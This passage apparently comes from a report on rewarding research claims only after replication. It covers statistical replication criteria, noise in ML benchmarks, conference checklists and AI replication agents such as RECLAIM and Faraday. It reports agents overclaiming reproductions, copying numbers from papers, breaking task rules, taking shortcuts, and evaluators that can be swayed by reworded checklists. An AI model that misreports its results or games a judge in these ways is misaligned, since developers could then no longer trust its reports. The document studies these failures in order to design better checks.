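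A test on newer models is therefore a test of generalization. If a dated claim fails it, the author should keep the credit for that claim. Some findings are short-lived because they were useful. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time building models that respond to problems people have observed. If a researcher reports a flaw and a company fixes it, withholding credit because the flaw is gone would punish the researcher for a useful warning. It would also push researchers toward topics that change slowly. It would be better to reward the dated claim once it passes on the original model, and to add a further reward if it also holds on later ones.

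A replicator can rerun an experiment only while the original model is still available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports how soon companies retire the models that medical researchers have used, and how many papers came out after their model was retired. Saved outputs would let a replicator reproduce the analysis, but not run the experiment again. If the developer treats a claim as failed because the model is gone, the author is penalized for a company's decision. If the developer treats it as passed, authors have a reason to choose models that are about to be retired. Where a company announces the retirement date in advance, the developer can avoid the problem by scheduling the check before then. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, also make the problem easier to avoid.

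## Deciding whether a result has replicated

Once a replicator has repeated an experiment, someone has to decide whether the two results agree. They will almost never be identical, because chance affects each new sample of people or training run differently. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 metrics that researchers have used or proposed for judging, explaining or predicting agreement. Heyard and colleagues concluded that none is best in general, because each is suited to a different question.

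### Seven criteria and one pair of studies

*A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (Held, 2018) gives an example that shows how the main criteria differ. An original study estimates an effect of 0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.25 to 0.89 and P = 0.0005. An equally large replication estimates 0.33, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.65 and P = 0.046. Below, O is the original estimate, R is the replication's estimate, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, which is about 0.16 for both studies.

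The most common rule, significance in the same direction, requires the replication to find an effect with the same sign as the original and P < 0.05. Held's pair passes. The rule is simple and works with almost any statistical test, but its outcome depends heavily on sample size. A huge replication can pass with an effect too small to matter, and a small one can fail even when it finds exactly the original effect. P-values also vary more between identical studies than researchers commonly think, as *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* points out. If an original result just reached P = 0.05 and its estimate was exactly right, an identical repeat would reach significance half the time.

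Another rule requires the original estimate to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, R ± 1.96 × SE(R). Since 0.57 lies between 0.01 and 0.65, the pair passes again. This rule treats the original estimate as exact, although it also contains chance error. It also favors small replications, because they have wider intervals. A much larger replication that found 0.35 with a standard error of 0.05 would leave little doubt that the effect exists, but the claim would fail because 0.57 lies outside the interval from 0.25 to 0.45.

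A prediction interval allows for error in both studies. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, show how to calculate the range of replication results that sampling error alone could produce. For estimates like Held's, the interval is O ± 1.96 × √(SE(O)² + SE(R)²), or about 0.12 to 1.02, which includes 0.33. But an imprecise original study is hard to contradict. Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, note that when an original result is close to P = 0.05, the interval will often include zero, so a replication that finds no effect still counts as a success. If credit depended on this rule, authors would gain by running small, noisy studies.

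Simonsohn (2015), in *Small telescopes*, proposed testing whether the effect is big enough for the original study to have detected it. The replicator first works out the effect size that would have given the original study a 33 percent chance of a significant result. The claim fails only if the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than this. In Held's example the threshold is about 0.25, so the replication's estimate of 0.33 does not fail the claim. The 33 percent is a convention. A more serious problem is that a very noisy replication can hardly ever show that an effect is too small, so a strict pass-or-fail version would let most claims through. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn treats such replications as uninformative and recommends a sample 2.5 times the original, which gives an 80 percent chance of an informative failure when there is no effect. A payment rule could also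 treat "uninformative" as a third outcome and hold the credit until the replicator has collected more data.

The replication Bayes factor is the probability of the replication data given the original study's results, divided by their probability given no effect. For Held's pair it is about 3, which passes if the developer accepts any value above 1 but not if the developer demands 10. The factor can mislead when neither the original results nor the assumption of no effect predicts the new data well. Suppose a larger replication found an effect of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.05. This effect is significant (P = 0.016), but it is so far below the original estimate of 0.57 that the Bayes factor would favor no effect by about 6 to 1.

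Held's own proposal, the sceptical p-value, starts with an imaginary sceptic who expects the effect to be near zero. The replicator calculates how strong this expectation must be for the original result to stop being convincing, then checks whether the replication conflicts with it. In the two-sided version, the replicator solves

(t₁²/z² − 1)(t₂²/z² − 1) = SE(O)²/SE(R)²

for z², taking the solution smaller than both t₁² and t₂², where t₁ = O/SE(O) and t₂ = R/SE(R). The sceptical p-value is then the ordinary two-sided P-value for z. In the example it is 0.083, so the pair fails at the 5 percent level even though both studies were significant. The value also rises when the replication's effect is smaller than the original's. The main objection is strictness. If a replication of the same size found exactly the same result, the claim would pass at 5 percent only if the original P-value was below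 about 0.0056. Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held (2022), in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value*, discuss a milder version in which an original result just short of significance can pass, provided that the replication finds a larger effect.

Equivalence tests reverse the usual burden of proof. The replicator chooses a margin in advance and must show that the two effects differ by less than that margin. If the margin is 0.2, Held's pair does not pass, because the difference could plausibly be anything from −0.14 to 0.62. Someone has to justify the margin, and a narrow one requires very large samples. But equivalence tests suit claims that something makes no difference, because a nonsignificant replication is weak evidence for such claims. The correspondence test combines an equivalence test with an ordinary test for a difference, and returns "indeterminate" when neither is significant,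 as with Held's pair.

### SCORE's replication study

The choice between these criteria matters a great deal. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE program's replication study, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims of positive results from 164 papers in 54 journals. The replication teams used the original materials where they could and registered their plans in advance, after a review that included an original author if one agreed to take part. The median sample was 545, compared with 206 in the original studies, and the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6 percent.

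The main criterion for replication was a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and 49.3 percent of the papers (80.8 of 164) met it. The count is fractional because each paper has equal weight, however many of its claims the teams tested. Counting each claim separately gives 151 of 274, or 55.1 percent. About 40 percent of papers showed no significant effect, and about 10 percent showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Rates ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63.1 percent in education, but with only 13 education papers, this difference could easily be chance. The papers were also not a random sample, because teams took on studies they had the skills and money to repeat.

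Tyner and colleagues then applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The table gives the rates for the criteria above and for meta-analysis, which pools the original and replication data and counts a claim as replicated if the combined effect is significant.

| Criterion | Held's example | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of both studies | Pass | 74.8% |
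| Small telescopes | Pass | 69.3% |
| Replication inside prediction interval | Pass | 51.2% |
| Replication Bayes factor | Pass if above 1 is enough | 49.5% |
| Significance in the same direction | Pass | 49.3% |
| Sceptical p-value | Fail at 5% | 48.6% |
| Correspondence test | Indeterminate | 44.8% |
| Original inside replication's confidence interval | Pass | 28.6% |

A funder that rewarded replication would pay for about 75 of 100 such papers under meta-analysis and about 29 under the confidence-interval rule. Some of the gap arises because not every criterion could be applied to every paper. But the criteria also give different results for the same papers, and the median correlation between pairs of criteria is only 0.51. Two criteria that credit a similar number of papers may therefore still lead the funder to pay different researchers.

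Meta-analysis is too lenient for deciding credit, because it counts the original result as part of the evidence that the result replicated. If Held's replication had found an effect of zero, the pooled result would still have been significant (P = 0.014). Tyner and colleagues suggest that such methods may be useful only when it is safe to assume that nobody selected the results for publication. A developer can't assume this about a system that earns credit for positive results. The confidence-interval rule is too strict for a claim that an effect exists, though it may suit a claim about the effect's exact size.

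For most claims, a significant result in the same direction as the original seems a reasonable default criterion if the replication is large enough to detect the smallest effect worth rewarding. The developer should choose the rule before the check, because anyone who could choose it afterward could often choose the outcome. Leaving the decision to expert judgment may change little, since the teams' subjective verdicts in SCORE had a 0.98 correlation with the significance rule.

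### Why effects shrink

In SCORE, the replication effect was smaller than the original for 80 percent of papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage would occur even if every researcher were honest and careful, because of regression to the mean. An unusually high result is partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next attempt.

Suppose a true effect is 0.20 and many teams study it, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their estimates average 0.20, but only those above about 0.196 are significant. If journals publish only these, the published estimates average about 0.28. Exact replications would average 0.20, so the effect would seem to have shrunk by more than a quarter although nothing was wrong with any of the studies. An AI research system that runs many experiments and submits the best one would create the same apparent shrinkage.

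It is unclear how much of the shrinkage in SCORE comes from selecting positive results. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results, but in a subsample of 200 papers almost 90 percent of all claims were significant anyway, so most of the selection had probably happened before publication. Flaws in the original studies could also have contributed, as could differences between the originals and the replications that nobody recognized as important.

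Shrinkage also leaves replications with less power than planned. Replicators often choose a sample that would give 90 percent power if the original estimate were right. In the example above, planning for 0.28 when the true effect is 0.20 gives only about 65 percent power. In a discussion paper for the Institute for Replication, Vu shows that, for reasons like this, replication rates should be expected to fall short of their target even under ideal conditions. A developer should therefore plan each check around an effect smaller than the claimed one. If authors know that the check will test the size of the effect, they also have a reason to claim less, for instance "at least 0.1" instead of "0.28".

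### How much machine learning results vary

Machine learning experiments are easier to repeat than experiments on people, but their results also vary. The seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The data split determines which examples it trains on and which it is tested on. Tuning, the search for good training settings, can select different settings, and different hardware or software can change the arithmetic slightly.

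Researchers have known for years that this variation can determine which method seems better. Bouthillier and colleagues showed in 2021 that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of settings all affect benchmark comparisons (recounted in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*). In the same year, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons in deep reinforcement learning were unreliable when based on a few runs per task. The recommended practice became reporting intervals, along with averages that a few extreme runs cannot dominate.

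The problem has returned with language models, partly because researchers test them on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each, without retraining them. Scores varied widely on benchmarks of 30 or 40 math problems, where each extra correct answer adds 2.5 to 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. They also retested methods that others had reported as improvements. The OpenRS models, with reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, scored between 28.9 and 31.3 on the 30-problem AIME 2024 exam, against 28.7 for the model they were built on. With standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points, these differences could easily be noise. Another model, DeepScaleR, showed a solid improvement. All of these models are small and old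 by now, but a 30-problem test would be noisy for any model that solves only some of the problems.

Larger benchmarks reduce this noise without removing it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times in each of 12 configurations on 500 software tasks. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, because small differences in computation still lead an agent to take different steps.

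Matching a single number is a poor test of replication. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two runs will land within 1 point of each other only about 36 percent of the time. A developer that required such a match would withhold credit from nearly two-thirds of honest authors. A match can also mislead, because most claims are about an improvement over a baseline. The new method's score may repeat perfectly even if the original improvement came from an unlucky baseline run.

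Retraining a model can add more variation than retesting it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the accuracy of language models fine-tuned with five seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the results of three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds varied by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. But all three runs reasoned in Greek, as intended, so a claim about the model's language would have replicated easily.

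Some results vary much less between runs. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), one model's scores across eight seeds had standard deviations of less than a point. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below half a point for a model that always chose its most likely answer, but warns against using them to compare models. Repeated runs on the same questions do not show how much the score would change with other questions of the same kind, and the choice of questions is usually the larger source of uncertainty. A replicator who wants to test a general claim about ability therefore needs new questions as well as new seeds.

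### Testing an improvement over a baseline

To check a claimed improvement, the replicator should run both methods several times, under the same conditions each time, and analyze the differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that such paired comparisons are more sensitive because variation that affects both methods equally cancels out.

Suppose an author claims that a new training method raises accuracy by 3 points. The replicator trains both methods with five new seeds, each of which also fixes the data split. These scores are invented:

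| Seed | Baseline | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 73.4 | 1.3 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.83, so the standard error of their mean is 0.83/√5, or 0.37. With five pairs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, from 0.3 to 2.3 points. The claim that the method beats the baseline passes, but the claim of a 3-point gain does not. If the replicator treated the two columns as separate samples instead of pairs, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 3.3 and settle neither claim. Even the paired interval is probably a little too narrow, since splits of one dataset share many examples.

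Five seeds were enough here because the differences were fairly consistent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of coding agent and language model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs favored the weaker combination 28 to 44 percent of the time, and they estimate that a reliable comparison would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination. They also cite an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 software tasks takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

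Averaging over runs also guards against rewarding the most suspicious result. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring runs.

### Wrongly released and wrongly withheld claims

Suppose the developer from the earlier example checks its 300 true claims and 700 false ones, and true claims pass 90 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent of the time. This false-pass rate is twice the one for a drug trial, and corresponds to a test at the 5 percent level that looks for an effect in only one direction. Then 270 true claims and 35 false ones pass, so the developer rewards 305 claims, about 11 percent of them false, and wrongly withholds reward from 30 true ones.

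The table shows how these figures change if the check has less power or the developer orders a second replication.

| Rule | True claims that pass each check | Claims paid | False claims paid | True claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 305 | 35 | 30 |
| One check | 50% | 185 | 35 | 150 |
| Must pass both of two checks | 90% | 245 | 2 | 57 |
| Must pass both of two checks | 50% | 77 | 2 | 225 |
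| Must pass at least one of two checks | 90% | 365 | 68 | 3 |

Low power withholds credit from half of the true claims, so false claims make up 19 percent of those rewarded, even though no more of them pass. For a machine learning claim, raising power from 50 to 90 percent takes about three times as many runs. Requiring a second success, as with two drug trials, removes nearly all the false claims but also removes 27 true ones. The developer needs to run the second check only on the 305 claims that passed the first. With weak checks, requiring a second success is not worthwhile, since three-quarters of the true claims would earn nothing. Letting authors try again after a failure nearly doubles the number of false claims rewarded. The figures for two checks assume that their errors are independent, which may not hold if both replicators are copies of the same AI system.

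The share of claims that are true matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same single check would pass 90 true claims and 45 false ones, so a third of the rewarded claims would be false.

In practice the developer would see only that 305 claims had passed. That total would also fit a batch with 464 true claims and a weaker check that passed 60 percent of them. The developer would then be withholding credit from about 186 true claims without knowing it. To tell these cases apart, the developer could mix in claims it already knows to be true or false and count how many of each kind pass.

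## Replication in machine learning: challenges, checklists and AI agents

Machine learning researchers have organized checks of published results since at least 2018. These checks rarely affect the original authors' credit, but they give an idea of how often claims would pass, what replicators need from authors, and how much of the work AI agents can do.

### The NeurIPS program and its checklist

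In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a policy on sharing code, a challenge to reproduce its papers, and a checklist for authors to complete when submitting. The checklist covered details a replicator would need, such as how authors had divided their data and which training settings they had tried.

Pineau and colleagues recount the objections to the code policy. Some data are confidential, some software belongs to companies, some experiments are too large for a reviewer to rerun, and people who reuse code also reuse its mistakes. In the end, the policy expected code only for accepted papers and did not make it mandatory.

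About 40 percent of authors said on the checklist that they had included code with their first submission. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those papers. In the other cases, the authors may have ticked the box wrongly or the reviewers may have overlooked the code. Reviewers reported in 5,298 survey responses that code was available, but in only 2,255 that they had looked at it.

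Other conferences adopted checklists over the next few years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these made a difference. The study used language models to check whether 56,800 papers published at five conferences between 2014 and 2024 documented seven things, including their code, datasets and hardware. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

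This improvement began before the checklists. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. They made 35 comparisons, covering seven items at each of five conferences. Improvement sped up in 15 of them, which is no more than chance would produce. The exception was descriptions of hardware, which increased faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

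Checklists could still have helped in ways this comparison would not show. Some items had little room to improve, since 91 percent of papers used open datasets by 2024, and the earlier trends might have slowed without checklists. However, a paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link, even if the link was broken.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent. That estimate deserves less weight because it relies on success rates from an earlier study of 22 papers, in which 6 of 7 papers with code and data were reproducible, compared with 5 of 15 with data alone.

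### Volunteer replicators

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at another conference, ICLR, in 2018. Most of the first participants were graduate students who repeated a paper's experiments as a final course project. Participants could later publish their work, first in the journal ReScience and from 2023 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, and replicators will present their accepted papers at the conference in Sydney (December 6 to 13).

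To enter the challenge, a replicator must get the study accepted by TMLR. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations, failures and partial successes, along with AI tools for replication and tests in new settings. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organizers argue that no paper is simply reproducible or not, and that the most insightful entries have examined specific claims closely. This is a good reason to give credit for individual claims instead of whole papers.

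*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes what is probably the largest replication effort by one person. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, dated from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Because Raff wrote new code, these were replications, not reproductions.

Raff counted a paper as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. For claims of very large speedups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a measured speedup of 300 times could confirm a claim of 700 times. If a paper compared its method with others, at least 90 percent of the method's rankings had to match. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10 percent of the originals. By these fairly generous standards, 162 papers, or 63.5 percent, succeeded.

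Success was related to whether a paper specified its training settings, how detailed its pseudocode was and how much computing it required. It was most strongly related to readability, but Raff measured this by how many readings he needed to produce an implementation, so the measure partly reflects how hard the paper was to replicate. Success was not detectably related to the year of publication or to the release of code, which could not have helped Raff directly but might have been a sign of a more replicable paper.

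The other 93 papers were not necessarily wrong. Pineau and colleagues point out that Raff's attempts succeeded 85 percent of the time when the authors helped and 4 percent of the time when they did not respond. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to answer. But some attempts probably failed because the papers left out details, and a rule that relied on the paper alone would have withheld credit from those papers too.

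### Comparing papers with their code

Reviewers seldom have time to test what authors declare on a checklist. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, presents AuditOwl, a system built to do some of this work. Its AI agents read a paper's code, compare it with the paper's claims, and write small programs to test many of the problems they find.

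Iversen and colleagues ran AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 87 had released code, and AuditOwl found 609 discrepancies in them, 388 of which it rated as medium or high severity. Most involved incomplete code or a method that differed from the paper's description. AuditOwl located the code behind every result it traced for only 8 papers.

An author can truthfully declare that code is available even when a replicator could not rerun many of the results. A developer who wants to reward research claims should therefore ask for the script behind each one rather than accept a general promise of code.

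AuditOwl's findings seem fairly reliable. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of them and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and another 8.3 percent trivial. This review checked only for false alarms, so AuditOwl may have missed other problems.

Checklist answers can also mislead an automated reviewer. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites a test of an AI assistant that compared NeurIPS checklists with manuscripts. The assistant's evaluations became more favorable when the testers rewrote the checklist explanations but left the manuscripts unchanged. An AI research system rewarded for favorable evaluations could learn to write better explanations without doing better research.

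### PaperBench and RECLAIM

Researchers have built many tests of how well AI agents can repeat published work, and these differ mainly in how much of that work the agent receives. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun released code that is known to work, and recent models have largely mastered it.

PaperBench (2025) was an early version of a much harder test, in which agents had to replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code. A language model graded the attempts using detailed rubrics written with the original authors' help. PaperBench remains a point of comparison for automated grading, but the papers are now more than two years old, so newer models may have been trained on both the papers and their code.

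In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they set one result for an AI agent to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a limit on computing time. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing but would still support the paper's central claim. For one paper, which proposes a way to adapt image models, the agent had to match the reported accuracy of 79.42 percent on a standard image test.

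The papers fall into three tiers, depending on what their authors had released. The first tier is reproduction, and the other two are replication.

| Tier | Missing from the release | What the agent must do | Papers | Success rate of the tier's best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Nothing | Run the released code and model | 34 | 41% |
| Retrain | The trained model | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 27% |
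| Reimplement | The code | Write the code from the paper's description | 33 | 15% |

Four agents each attempted every paper once, for a total of 400 attempts. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audited the evidence. It traced each reported number to the run that produced it and gave a score of zero if, for example, the agent had copied the number from the paper. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with the auditor's (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

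The agents themselves claimed 128 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the auditor confirmed only 10, so at least 33 of its claims were not confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. A developer therefore can't rely on a replicator's own report of success, even after applying a fixed discount for optimism.

More computing time would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29 percent of their budget on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent wrote its own implementation of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. The successful agents usually ran the authors' script, and when they had to rebuild something, they tested it against a number in the paper before using much computing time.

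Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the best agents available, because Claude, GPT and Gemini models cost too much. Stronger agents would presumably succeed more often. The researchers also did not have people repeat the experiments on the same computers. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but still missed the target. Some of those misses could be due to a different seed or different hardware, and others to an error in the original paper.

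### Checking thousands of economics articles

Agents do better when authors have to supply complete materials. Several leading economics journals have long required a package of data and code with each article. This requirement allowed Schwartz and colleagues to run their language-model workflow on thousands of articles, whereas earlier reproducibility studies examined dozens or hundreds.

The language model first tries to reproduce the original calculations, partly to check that it has understood them. It then tests how sensitive the results are. In one test, it removed a small amount of data from the analyses in 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, removing a single unit, such as one person or one region, changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent.

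A human replicator would rarely have time to run this robustness test on so many articles. But an article may report many estimates, and one fragile estimate need not undermine its main conclusion. The researchers are still revising the workflow and its figures. One of them, Schwartz, worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

The model also looks for improvements. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Authors may more readily accept a replicator that gives them something useful than one that only reports errors.

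### Two audits of ICML 2026

Two groups used AI to check papers from ICML 2026, and their results show that the outcome depends heavily on what counts as a check. SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 papers that the conference selected for talks from 23,918 submissions. The main figures appear in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers anymore", 2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

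SAI's system downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. It completed these steps for 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80 percent in 8. For the median paper, it reproduced 28 to 30 percent of the claims.

These figures include several kinds of failure that do not show that a claim was false. If SAI leaves out experiments that it did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rises to between 42 and 50 percent. Other runs failed because of missing files, incomplete instructions or broken software, and four papers depended on models that companies had since withdrawn.

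SAI did find errors that directly undermine a claim. One paper reported a method that trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the figure was 6.31 percent in the model its authors released. Another reported scores from a judge model, but SAI could not find that model in the code.

Even with everything available, a full check can be expensive. SAI estimated that rerunning all of a paper's experiments at Google Cloud's list prices would cost a median of $8,900. For 17 of the 105 papers it would cost more than $100,000, and for one nearly $2.2 million.

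The second audit was a public competition. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited people to have their coding agents reproduce ICML papers over 19 days in July and August. Participants published a logbook for each attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

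An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of these papers, and every claim in 266 of them. In 23 percent, at least one claim was falsified or disputed. Some of the errors were real and important, including a flawed theorem and a training objective in the code that differed from the one analyzed in the paper. Several authors confirmed the problems and began making corrections.

Under the Hugging Face (2026) rules, a participant earned two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one point for a small "toy" test, and nothing otherwise. The top finishers could win computing credits. Awarding equal points for both outcomes is sensible because it gives the replicator no reason to prefer either. But an inconclusive result earned nothing, so a participant who was unsure still had a reason to present the evidence as decisive.

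Awarding a point for toy tests also encouraged low-effort work. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed such tests only when the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible. But in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant JIghomena tested a paper on processing long texts by having a Claude model answer ten math problems, and an unrelated paper on detecting deception by having the same model answer five. JIghomena expected two points for each paper.

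Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A comment under a post by ProCreations, who came second, gives an example. A paper claimed that a mathematical result held over a range of values including the endpoint 2/3. One team tested exactly 2/3 and found that the result failed there. Another tested mostly values well inside the range, found that the result held, and attributed a miss near the endpoint to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion.

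By the commenter's count, the same language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Using one judge makes scores more comparable, but any systematic error in its judgments affects all of them. As the example shows, the judge assessed how well each logbook supported its conclusion, but did not combine the evidence into one verdict on the claim, which a developer needs in order to release credit. In this example the endpoint test should decide the verdict, because the claim covers the endpoint and the other team's main tests did not.

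Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which a team declared a result incorrect after comparing running times in different units, and the organizers withdrew the verdict.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

Most agents that attempt replications were trained mainly for other work, such as programming. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained one specifically for replication. They created Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent should design a faithful smaller version.

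The agent they trained, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Its reward comes from a judge, in several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a scoring guide for the task without seeing the missing figure. Faraday never sees the guide.
2. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, spends up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, its actions and the figure it produced, and can rerun the code. It also sees the original figure.
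3. The judge gives five scores between 0 and 1: for how closely the figures match, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it acted honestly. The reward is their average.
4. The judge does this three times, and the three rewards are averaged to reduce noise.
5. Faraday makes eight attempts at each task. Training makes the behavior in its better attempts more likely and the behavior in its worse ones less likely.

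An attempt can take many turns, so the judge also weights each turn by how much it contributed to the outcome. If an attempt has two turns of equal length and the judge rates the first as three times as important as the second, the first gets a weight of 1.5 and the second 0.5. The average weight stays at 1, so only the distribution of credit changes. Falck and colleagues found that this weighting and the repeated judging helped keep training stable.

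By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73 percent of the tasks it had trained on and 60 percent of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. It also took fewer shortcuts in the examples that Falck and colleagues describe. In one, a small neural network failed to learn to produce a rhythm, and the coding model tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network, as the paper's claim required.

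The judge is less reliable than these results suggest. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts on the tasks where their judge disagreed most with a simpler judge. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the judge's agreement with the experts was only 0.19. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.30, so ranking these attempts is hard for people too. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 was also both the judge and Faraday's coding tool, so the two could miss the same errors.

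A more serious problem for replication-gated credit is that the agent is rewarded as if the paper were right. If the original figure is wrong, an agent that runs the experiment properly will produce a different figure and may lose marks both for not matching the original and for not supporting the claim. Scores for honesty and sound method only partly offset this. Faraday was trained on well-known papers, most of which presumably hold up, but a replicator whose results determine credit must also be good at rejecting false claims. Its training should include some claims known to be false, with full reward for finding that they fail.

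### What a failed attempt shows

When an agent fails to confirm a claim, the claim may be false, the author may have left something out, or the agent may not be good enough. Dong and colleagues had to tell these cases apart at STAI-X 2026, a conference that would not publish an accepted paper until its authors had resolved any problems found in a reproducibility check. An AI agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and 85 of the checks were unsuccessful. In 68 of those, the system found no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because the data was private or because the authors had explained beforehand that the full experiment took too long to run.

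Of the 48 successful checks, 3 still required a correction or an explanation. A successful run can also leave the experiment itself untested, because a script can reproduce a table exactly by reading numbers that the authors saved earlier.

Agents also make mistakes that look like problems with the paper. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report*, an AI-generated review of one submission's code, lists calls to "gpt-5", "o3" and "o4-mini" as a critical fault because the auditor believed these models did not exist. All three are real, but the auditor's knowledge was out of date.

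A weak agent's failure to replicate a claim is very little evidence that the claim is false. Suppose that, in the example of 300 true claims and 700 false ones, the replicator confirms 15 percent of true claims, like the best RECLAIM agent on papers without code, and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false ones. It would then fail 255 true claims and 665 false ones. About 28 percent of the failed claims would be true, barely less than the 30 percent the developer started with. If it confirmed 90 percent of true claims instead, only about 4 percent of the failed claims would be true. The 15 percent figure is probably too low for the strongest current agents, and some of the RECLAIM papers may have been wrong. But a developer needs to measure how often its replicator confirms true claims before treating failures as evidence.

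The developer can also make each failed replication more informative by having the agent first reproduce an undisputed result, such as the score of a well-known baseline. If the agent can't do that, the developer should hold the credit and try another replicator. If files are missing, the developer can return the claim to its author. But if the agent reproduces the baseline and then finds no improvement from the new method over enough random seeds, the failure counts against the claim.

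## When the replicator is a copy of the system that made the claim

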